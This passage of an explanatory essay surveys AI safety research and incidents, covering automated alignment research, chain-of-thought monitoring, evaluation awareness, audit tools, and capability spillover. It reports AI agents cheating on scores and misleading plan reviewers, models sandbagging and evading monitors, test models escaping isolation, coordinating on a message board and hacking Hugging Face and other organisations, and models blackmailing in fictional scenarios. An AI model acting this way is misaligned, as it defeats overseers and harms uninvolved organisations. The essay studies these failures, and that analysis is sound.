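Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison was uneven. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck alone would raise it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check for damage. It is fairer to conclude that agents can try many more ideas than people can, at about $4 an hour in computing charges compared with the $150 an hour paid to the human researchers.

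In another experiment, a somewhat weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best model trained on this data scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, close to the 72 per cent scored by the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the score on that same audit, and the early version of Opus 4.8 had already received some alignment training.

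Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Mostly the agents resubmitted an unchanged model in case it scored higher by chance, but in eight cases they tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. The researchers warn that an agent that optimized harder for its score could hide its cheating better, and that their results cover only failures that people can already measure. They did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

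### Errors that reviewers miss

Deciding whether a new model is safe is harder, because there is no agreed answer to check the decision against. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that AI systems doing safety research could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment without intending to deceive. Developers train these systems on human approval. If that training removes the errors that reviewers catch, most of the remaining errors will be ones that reviewers miss.

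Evidence from several studies is also hard to combine. Ten studies may each suggest that a model is safe, but if they all rest on the same mistaken assumption about how models behave, together they provide little more evidence than one. AI systems that do this research are likely to share assumptions if they were trained the same way, and they can write more papers than people have time to read carefully.

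Human science has similar problems. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the ether, a medium for light that most nineteenth-century physicists believed in until experiments showed they were wrong. But releasing a dangerous AI system could be the experiment that exposes the mistake. This argument is persuasive for very capable systems, though developers still find and correct many mistakes in present systems after release.

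### Reading a model's reasoning

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers use other AI systems to check these steps for signs of cheating or sabotage. Supervisors can therefore see some of the model's planning, which the guards in Engels's games mostly could not. But training a model against a monitor can teach it to pass the monitor's checks without behaving any better.

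OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with its new model GPT-6 Astra, acknowledged that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors in sabotage tasks.

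These findings come largely from tests in which people asked for evasion. OpenAI also reported that Astra was better aligned overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but if some of the flags depended on reading the model's reasoning, a model that revealed less of its reasoning would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods that do not rely on the chain of thought.

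Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* notes that OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper describing monitoring AI reasoning as valuable but "fragile". Design choices are part of what makes it fragile. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes concern about looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times and so can do more work without writing anything down. The experts it quotes worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

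### Whether supervision is a treadmill

The comparison with pests depends on whether the target adapts. An AI model adapts to its supervisor more directly than a weed adapts to a herbicide, because developers use the supervisor's verdicts to change the model. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 versions of a model, of which 890 behave well, 100 misbehave in ways a monitor detects and 10 misbehave in ways it misses. Discarding every version the monitor flags cuts the share that misbehave from 11 per cent to about 1 per cent. But the monitor cannot detect the 10 bad versions that remain, so the developer needs a different monitor to make further progress.

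The example also shows where the comparison fails. An insect in a sprayed field has to resist the poison or die, while a model can pass inspection by behaving well, as 890 of these versions do. Misbehaviour that the monitor misses will spread only if it brings an advantage, for instance because undetected cheating earns a higher score than honest work. Developers can often remove that advantage because they choose the training data and the rewards. They can also return to an earlier version and retrain it, which farmers cannot do with pests. Another option is to keep some tests out of training, as Chen and colleagues did. A hidden test is somewhat like a refuge in a field of Bt cotton, which leaves part of the pest population without pressure to adapt, but the test becomes less useful each time developers use it to choose between versions.

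Developers have to be willing to use this freedom. Retraining takes time and money, and a company that gives up an efficient design to keep its models readable may fall behind one that doesn't. Developers are therefore tempted to leave the sacrifice to others, as farmers who plant refuges are.

The answers to the other questions about fixes are also mixed. The cause of the problem remains, because developers still cannot specify exactly what they want, and each new model needs aligning again. Use is likely to grow, because cheaper supervision makes it practical to run more AI agents on more important work. Each agent, like each of Weinberg's reactors, then has to become safer just to keep the total risk the same. Safeguards that rely on the same model can also share weaknesses. In Chen's experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, reviewed the code and judged the suspected cheating.

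Estimating the ratio *r* depends mostly on whether the failures can be measured. The ratio seems to be well below 1 for failures with good tests, since the agents reduced those failures and found no comparable new ones, although they checked for only a few kinds of damage. There is no basis for estimating *r* for failures that nobody has learned to measure.

### If every system does what its operator wants

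*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, raises a problem that could remain even if alignment succeeded. Governments and companies listen to ordinary people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI systems can do more of what people do, institutions will have less need to listen to people. This can happen without any system rebelling. Each organisation only has to automate a little further to keep up with its rivals, and deal more with other automated organisations because they respond faster. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Christiano's warning that machine learning improves people's ability to "get what we can measure", to the detriment of aims that are harder to measure.

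Companies could hand supervision over to AI systems too. A company that waits for people to review the research done by its AI systems will be slower than one that lets another AI system review it. As people get less practice at reviewing, they become worse at it, and removing them looks more reasonable. Illich described a similar process with cars, which changed cities until people could no longer get around on foot.

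*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios take uninterrupted technical progress for granted. Societies have also kept people in roles that machines could fill, for example by insisting on human judges and elected legislators. Another reply, based on Carlsmith's proposals, is that AI systems could help people foresee a loss of influence and negotiate agreements to prevent it. But people would have to be able to tell good advice from bad. Carlsmith distinguishes using AI systems as researchers from "hand-off", the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful part in checking the systems' work. Before that point, reviewers who find serious errors can still tell a developer to stop using the systems for research.

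## Using AI systems to test and audit AI systems

Reviewers can stop relying on a faulty system only if they find the fault. They look for faults mainly with evaluations, which are structured tests of a model. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as how long a programming task it can finish. An alignment evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it has a chance to lie, cheat or weaken the controls on it. AI systems now do much of the work of writing the tasks, running them and grading the results.

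### An audit run by models

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source auditing tool, in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan et al., 2026) describes how it works. Researchers briefly describe the kind of situation to test, and an AI auditor invents the details and plays the user. If the model under test tries to read a file or send an email, the auditor makes up the result. Another AI system, the judge, then scores the transcript for deception, flattery and other faults.

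Using AI systems as auditors and judges makes very large audits possible. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two AI auditors each ran 181 instructions on every model tested, producing 362 transcripts per model. Three AI judges scored each transcript, for a total of 1,086 scores per model. People could read 362 transcripts for one model, but they could hardly do so for every version a developer trains.

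To learn how much such auditors miss, researchers plant faults in models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to not admit it. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses. At least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best extra tool, which had a second AI system write many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Summaries of Petri audits lowered the original rate slightly, to 30.9 per cent, though Petri's standard scenarios were not designed to find these behaviours. The investigator was a fairly small model, so a stronger one might do better. But ten guesses are generous, and the best tools helped much less with models trained more thoroughly to hide their behaviour.

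Using more auditors helps, up to a point. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent discovered a model's hidden goal in 13 per cent of attempts, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents did so in 42 per cent. If agents failed independently, at least one agent in a group of four would succeed 43 per cent of the time. The agents therefore probably share blind spots, or pooling their findings loses some correct answers.

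AI auditors also raise false alarms. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) presents an agent that looks for customers who retrain a model for harmful purposes. It detects about half of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent customers. If 10 customers in 10,000 are malicious, it flags about 5 of them along with about 100 innocent ones, and someone has to investigate all 105 or so.

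Even counting false alarms is difficult. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) tested an AI auditor on scientific results and data, some with planted faults and some that were supposed to be clean. When the researchers read its complaints about the clean items, they found that it had flagged real defects they had introduced by accident.

A good score can also mislead. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests in which AI auditors gave several models chances to weaken the controls on them. In a scenario that tested whether models would copy themselves elsewhere, some scored perfectly only because they had not noticed that a shutdown would interrupt their work. A more perceptive model with the same inclinations might have scored worse.

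### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In September 2025, Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems, and OpenAI reported that it rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during an experimental training run. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a rise from 20 to 80 per cent over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, on Anthropic's own tests. The figures come from different tests, so they do not form one trend. Such figures usually count only the suspicions a model states, so they may miss cases where it notices a test without mentioning it.

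Li and colleagues therefore asked 12 models directly whether each of 746 records came from a test or from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each company did best. A model that can make this distinction when asked may still not make it unprompted during a test.

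If a model misbehaves in a share *m* of real situations, recognises a share *a* of tests and behaves perfectly in those, a test will measure

measured rate = *m*(1 − *a*)

With a true rate of 1 per cent, the test measures 0.79 per cent when *a* is 20.6 per cent, but only 0.2 per cent when *a* is 80 per cent. This is a worst case, since Ahlqvist and colleagues observe that current models rarely seem to game their tests. But even the suspicion that a model is gaming a test can make the result unusable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one leading model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

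Researchers have responded by again using AI, this time to make tests more realistic. In Petri 2.0, another model checks each of the auditor's moves and sends implausible ones back for rewriting. Together with better instructions, this cut evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3 per cent. But the new scenarios placed temptations later in the conversation and among more routine material, and some models missed them.

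Ahlqvist and colleagues went further and had a copy of the model being tested criticise the auditor's drafts and choose the most realistic. They then showed the model an audit beside a record of real use and asked which was more realistic. A perfect imitation would be picked 50 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the audit 26 per cent of the time, up from 10 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.8 picked it 7 per cent of the time, up from 2. The auditors also drifted further from what they were supposed to test.

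In the realistic audits, Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm buried in routine work, whereas it had refused in blunter audits. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, misbehaved less, mainly because the calmer scenarios no longer led it to take drastic steps such as alerting a regulator against orders. Since greater realism made one model look worse and the other better, the older scores seem to have partly reflected how the auditors staged the scenarios.

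There is also a limit to how realistic an audit can be. In one Anthropic study, giving the auditor real software and instructions from deployed products raised the share of audits judged more realistic from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent. But *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports that better-written user messages alone did not help, because the harmful scenarios gave the test away. Such scenarios are absent from most real conversations, but an audit needs them to test whether a model will assist a crime.

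Testers have to keep making their tests more realistic because newer models are better at detecting them, and each gain in realism takes more computing. Developers can avoid part of this problem by monitoring models in real use, which requires no simulation, but any harm the models cause there is real.

### One model with three time horizons

A model can also spoil a measurement by cheating. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do by themselves, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

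| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

How cheating is counted can make a large difference to a model's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50 per cent. Suppose a model honestly completes three of ten long tasks, honestly fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if those four tasks are left out and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. The tasks would be beyond the model's horizon under the first rule, at it under the second and within it under the third.

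METR considered none of its three estimates robust. It relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Researchers increasingly use AI judges to catch cheating, but people still have to decide how to score it. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) mentions one such judge that raised 23 flags for misuse of test data.

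METR found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to hide their misbehaviour. METR argued that test results cannot distinguish an honest model from one that is good at hiding misbehaviour, so evaluators also need to see how the developer trains and monitors the model.

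### Tests that reached real organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests in which models had to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got past the controls meant to isolate them, shared discoveries on an improvised message board, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that the models hacked four other services.

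OpenAI blamed the models' tendency to look for ways to cheat, which earlier training had rewarded, and to persist with tasks that seemed impossible. It also blamed their tendency to communicate without permission and adopt one another's goals. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22 per cent) that no model had ever solved. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the models discussed on the message board. Most of the models involved had already obtained the hidden answer by cheating, but they carried on because they wrongly believed that the grading program would also check how they had found it.

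People had made mistakes too. OpenAI was not monitoring the models' reasoning during these tests. It later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. One team had noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in July did not grasp the significance of these findings.

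Other companies had similar cases. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models entered the systems of three real organisations during tests the company had set up incorrectly. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Meta has also disclosed that a model reached a real organisation during testing.

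These incidents look like iatrogenesis, or harm caused by the remedy. The break-in at Hugging Face was certainly harm from testing, because OpenAI had told the models to attack software and given them weaker safeguards than its customers' models have. But the models had already evaded internet restrictions and left one another messages during training in May and June. The test turned an existing tendency into an attack, and so revealed a danger OpenAI had not understood.

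OpenAI tried to measure how much the test conditions contributed by repeating the tests with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. The models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100, so most of the risk per task came from the test conditions. But if customers ran a hundred times as many comparable tasks, the expected number of break-ins would be about the same as in the original tests.

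Testing does not seem to have passed Illich's second threshold, beyond which more of it does more harm than good. OpenAI says the models obtained limited private data from Hugging Face but did not affect OpenAI customers' data, and what it learned has changed how it trains models. The incident is a reason to test more safely. Still, it harmed companies that had not agreed to take part, whereas a patient can usually refuse a risky diagnostic procedure.

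### Whether the pauses were restraint

Much of the response was more technique. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in reinforcement learning (training by reward) or in evaluations. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), this monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the work being monitored. The company also built stronger barriers between systems. It expects models to "soon drive most security work, including defending against other models", which is close to what Ellul predicted.

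Developers also stopped some of their work. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

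On 20 September a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company's statement that training and internal use resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause. In late September, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority.

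The two training pauses were mostly waiting time. OpenAI said it had used the August pause to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring, and it ended the September pause once it had repaired the weaknesses it found. The company gave up some progress during each pause, but it did not decide to do without the technology. Shelving a model is a larger sacrifice because the company had a product to sell, though a safer successor could soon replace it.

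One restriction has outlasted the pauses. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that OpenAI now trains its leading models without live internet access and gives them stored copies of web pages instead. This resembles the switch to unleaded petrol more than the end of the shoe-shop X-ray machine, because OpenAI replaced a hazardous part of training.

OpenAI used the time its fix gave it, which counters a possible objection from Weinberg's critics that nobody uses such time. Teams of its AI agents attacked the new defences and found unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites depend on, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Fixing that flaw protects people who have nothing to do with AI. The September incident was also much smaller than the one in July,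 as one would expect if *r* is below 1. But two incidents are too few to establish a trend, and in October two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported several more weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

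### Who audits the developers

OpenAI has promised to slow or stop its work if continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk. But the company itself decides what is unacceptable, and it loses money by stopping. Outside auditors could make such promises easier to trust. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

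METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on private information. It therefore warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Beck complained that the producers of a hazard help decide what counts as evidence of it, and in this case OpenAI also controls who may examine the model.

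In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Embedded evaluators could watch training as it happens, and METR says traditional testing before release cannot replace this. But they might become reluctant to offend a company that can withdraw their access.

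Later that month, six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 and California's registry of AI auditors are part of a separate effort to give auditing a legal basis. The public can use a registry to find out who the auditors are, but auditors also need the right to inspect internal systems and publish their findings. Even with those rights, they would have far too many records to read unaided, so they would probably rely on AI systems to audit them and would need to know how much those systems miss.

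## AI safety methods that also make AI more capable

Work meant to make AI safer can also make it more capable or more useful, an effect called capability spillover. Better auditing and monitoring, for example, would let companies trust AI systems with longer and more valuable tasks. A model that does what people ask causes less trouble and is also a better product. It attracts customers and investors, whose money helps pay for a more powerful model that needs new safety work. This loop resembles Ellul's self-augmentation, in which techniques lead to further techniques without anyone planning the overall result.

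### How human feedback became a product

The clearest case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's comparisons of its answers. Paul Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015 and joined OpenAI in 2017 to work on it. In a 2023 post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he explains that he saw RLHF as a first step towards debate and other ways of supervising advanced AI. These also rely on expensive human judgements, and most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought training AI that way was impractical. His colleagues began applying RLHF to language models in 2018. Some of them later started putting it into products, and a separate team grew out of that work.

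*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) presented OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained partly on comparisons of answers to prompts that users had submitted. People preferred its answers to those of a GPT-3 of the same size about 85 per cent of the time. The extra training took less than 2 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in a similar way and which reached an estimated 100 million users in about two months.

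Training AI with human feedback mostly made its existing abilities easier to use. Christiano argued that it does not seem to add the kinds of capability most relevant to catastrophic risk, and that it speeds up AI development only indirectly, by making AI more useful. But making AI more useful is what brings in money.

### Christiano and his critics

Whether this spillover did harm depends on what would have happened without the research. Christiano thought little would have changed. He believed that companies could have trained models to imitate good conversations, which worked nearly as well, and that other researchers would have developed training on human feedback anyway. In his view, ChatGPT attracted so much attention because the public had not noticed how good language models had become, and people would have found out soon, probably when GPT-4 appeared. He guessed that his own work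 at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He pointed out that no other company focused on capabilities had set up its own system for human feedback, apart from Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. He put the time between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was almost two and a half years. This helps his case, because rivals had even longer to copy the method.

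Habryka's other evidence was Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that insulted and threatened users in February 2023. He relied on an outsider's guess about its training, and took Sydney as an example of what companies would have had to sell without human feedback. If the guess was right, imitation was a poor substitute for that feedback. But Sydney could also search the web, which gave users another way to provoke it, so its training may not be the only reason it behaved badly.

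The exchange narrowed the disagreement. Habryka thought ChatGPT had an effect equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano called this unreasonable until he learned that Habryka was comparing it with a total of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, which made the increase only 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano then estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, and Habryka estimated 8 to 16, though neither had much data. Habryka worried even more that Google and Microsoft would now race each other.

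Christiano claims that others would have developed human feedback anyway. If so, he deserves less blame for its harms but also less credit for its safety benefits, most of which would have come without him. His work still gave the method earlier to people who wanted to use it for harder problems, though he conceded that this benefit came more slowly than he had hoped. He had expected methods such as debate to start working on models roughly a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop human feedback and worked on something else in the meantime.

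Some critics also argue that training on human feedback masks problems, because it removes behaviour that looks bad and may leave behaviour that only looks good. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without human feedback, and can use it to create realistic examples of deception to study. He also doubted that companies would look for deeper remedies without it, since they would probably try other superficial fixes first.

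### Whether safety tests measure safety

To judge whether safety is keeping up with capability, researchers need to measure the two separately. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how well existing tests allow this. For each of 26 chat models, they combined scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into one capability score. They used principal component analysis, which weights the tests so that the combined score captures as much of the difference between models as possible, in this case about 71 per cent.

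Ren and colleagues then ranked the same models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. For comparison, two ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68. The researchers treated anything below 0.4 as low. Higher scores mean safer behaviour throughout the table.

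| Safety test | What earns a good score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat refusals | −0.31 |
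| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half the safety tests that Ren and colleagues examined largely tracked capability. A company can raise its score on these tests by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. The MT-Bench result is directly relevant to training on human feedback. People prefer answers from smarter models, so training for approval partly rewards ability.

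The choice of scoring formula can determine whether a test tracks capability. Suppose one model is right 60 per cent of the time and always states 60 per cent confidence, while another is right 95 per cent of the time and always states 95 per cent confidence. In both cases, stated confidence matches accuracy exactly. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), is 0.24 for the first model and 0.05 for the second. Lower is better, so the second model's confidence appears about five times as reliable, when the model is only more accurate. Another measure, which compares confidence with accuracy directly, had a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy, compared with 0.96 for the Brier score.

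A safety problem can be real even when scores on tests for it correlate highly with capability. The correlation may mean that more capable models will have less of the problem, in which case Ren and colleagues suggest that researchers work on something else. They found that capable models score well on some safety tests, but they did not measure whether safety methods make models more capable. Part of the correlation may instead arise because the most capable models have had the most safety training.

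Ren and colleagues called alignment theory a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding safety research. Their data show that arguments about which tests measure safety are unreliable, but this does not refute the theory's warnings about future systems, which the tests did not cover.

### Later studies of safety tests

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* and partly confirmed the finding. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability tests than to other tests of the same kind. In one common bias test, for example, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly.

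Their results also make it harder to compare "safety" with capability, because no single score can show whether safety as a whole is improving. Models that ranked high on one test of refusing harmful requests often ranked low on another, and models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that even the direction of a relationship can depend on which models researchers include. Among 21 models, the more capable ones more often resorted to blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safe behaviour. Among 40 models, the correlation was −0.16, which could easily be chance. A trade-off between two safety tests looked strong in seven models and disappeared in 18. These results are also a reason for caution about Ren's figures, which came from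 only 26 chat models.

Wang and colleagues also found that models of similar capability from different developers differed in safety, which suggests that developers' choices matter. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability much more than greater general capability would predict. Greater capability sometimes doesn't improve safety at all. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test about human rights, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

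### Interpretability and automated research

Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its answers. Ren and colleagues left it out because it had no well-established tests, but it has produced at least one clear spillover into capabilities. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and continue it. Later that year Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used a task based on this finding to design H3, a faster alternative to the transformer, which is the standard design for language models. Such alternatives have not replaced the transformer, though some developers combine the two. We can't tell from one case how common such spillovers are, but it shows that understanding models better can help people build them as well as check them.

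Safety work feeds back into capability sooner when AI systems do the research. An agent that can propose a training method, try it and read the results can work on a model's honesty or its programming, depending on which score its developers ask it to raise. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models went from reproducing about 20 per cent of published results on one test in 2024 to nearly all of them fifteen months later. The ability to reproduce results is useful both for checking a safety study and for copying a rival's advance.

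In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means Claude completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area measured. Anthropic made this assessment itself, using its own models and internal records such as Slack messages, so the figure needs outside confirmation.

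It also gives little information about speed. If those tasks took up 26 per cent of research time and Claude finished them instantly, while everything else took as long as before, research overall would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). This fits Anthropic's finding that AI has not yet produced a sustained twofold acceleration. But AI also collaborates on most of the remaining work, so the effect could be larger.

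Outside evaluators at METR questioned such findings in their *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers models up to Claude Opus 4.6. They doubted that surveys could reliably measure how much AI accelerates research, and thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the chance that research could speed up a great deal before AI fully automates it. *Over eight months of progress in two* argues that Anthropic made at least half a year's normal progress in two months with Claude Mythos Preview. That would be a threefold acceleration, though two months is too short a period to show that it lasted.

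Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents is a safety measure that also makes much of its capability research possible. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, in The Business Times, reports that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor screened every action and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards, and people looked at only about 50 cases a week. Anthropic could hardly run so many agents responsibly without these monitors.

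### Differential development

A rule against all safety methods that also make AI more capable would exclude most of the useful ones. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed trying to develop protective technologies faster than dangerous ones, an approach now known as differential development. On this view, some spillover into capabilities is acceptable if the work increases safety more than danger.

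One way to make the condition exact is to let *D* be the yearly harm that AI systems would do without safeguards, and *f* the share of it that safeguards fail to prevent. The expected harm is *D* × *f*. If a safety method raises *D* by a fraction *c* and cuts *f* by a fraction *s*, it multiplies the harm by

(1 + *c*)(1 − *s*)

The method is worth having if this product, which is the ratio *r* for this kind of fix, is below 1. That requires *c* to be less than *s*/(1 − *s*). Here *c* has to include any extra danger from wider use and earlier arrival, but only the part that would not have arisen without the method.

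Suppose *D* is 100 and safeguards miss 10 per cent of the harm. Over the next year *D* doubles for other reasons, and ordinary safety work reduces the share missed to 6 per cent. A new method would reduce it further, to 4.5 per cent.

| | Harm without safeguards | Share missed | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Next year, without the method | 200 | 6% | 12 |
| With the method, spillover of 10% | 220 | 4.5% | 9.9 |
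| With the method, spillover of 25% | 250 | 4.5% | 11.25 |
| With the method, spillover of 50% | 300 | 4.5% | 13.5 |

The method cuts the share missed by a quarter, so it breaks even at a spillover of one third. At a spillover of 25 per cent, people are better off with the method than without it, but still in more danger than the year before. A method can therefore pass the test even if AI development as a whole fails it.

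The same formula shows how much the disagreement between Christiano and Habryka matters. If the danger doubles every year, bringing AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks raises it by about 1 to 5 per cent at any given time. Human feedback would have to prevent roughly the same percentage of the remaining harm to offset this increase. With Habryka's figure of 8 to 16 weeks, it would have to prevent about 10 to 19 per cent.

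The formula has limits. Gains against one harm may not make up for increases in another. For example, making a model give fewer offensive answers does not protect people from a model that helps design weapons. Lost time also matters more at some stages than at others. Christiano expected most of the effective safety work to happen when AI systems were close to being dangerous. If ChatGPT moved the whole timetable forward, researchers lost early weeks, when few people were working on the problem, but they will lose the most productive weeks if the extra investment shortens the final stage.

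Developers can estimate part of *c* and *s* for a single method by training the same model with and without it and testing both versions. Ren and colleagues want researchers to report how strongly each new safety test correlates with capability. They prefer tests that control for capability by design, because researchers tend to drop separate controls once a score becomes popular. Laboratory tests still do not measure the investment and extra use that a better product attracts.

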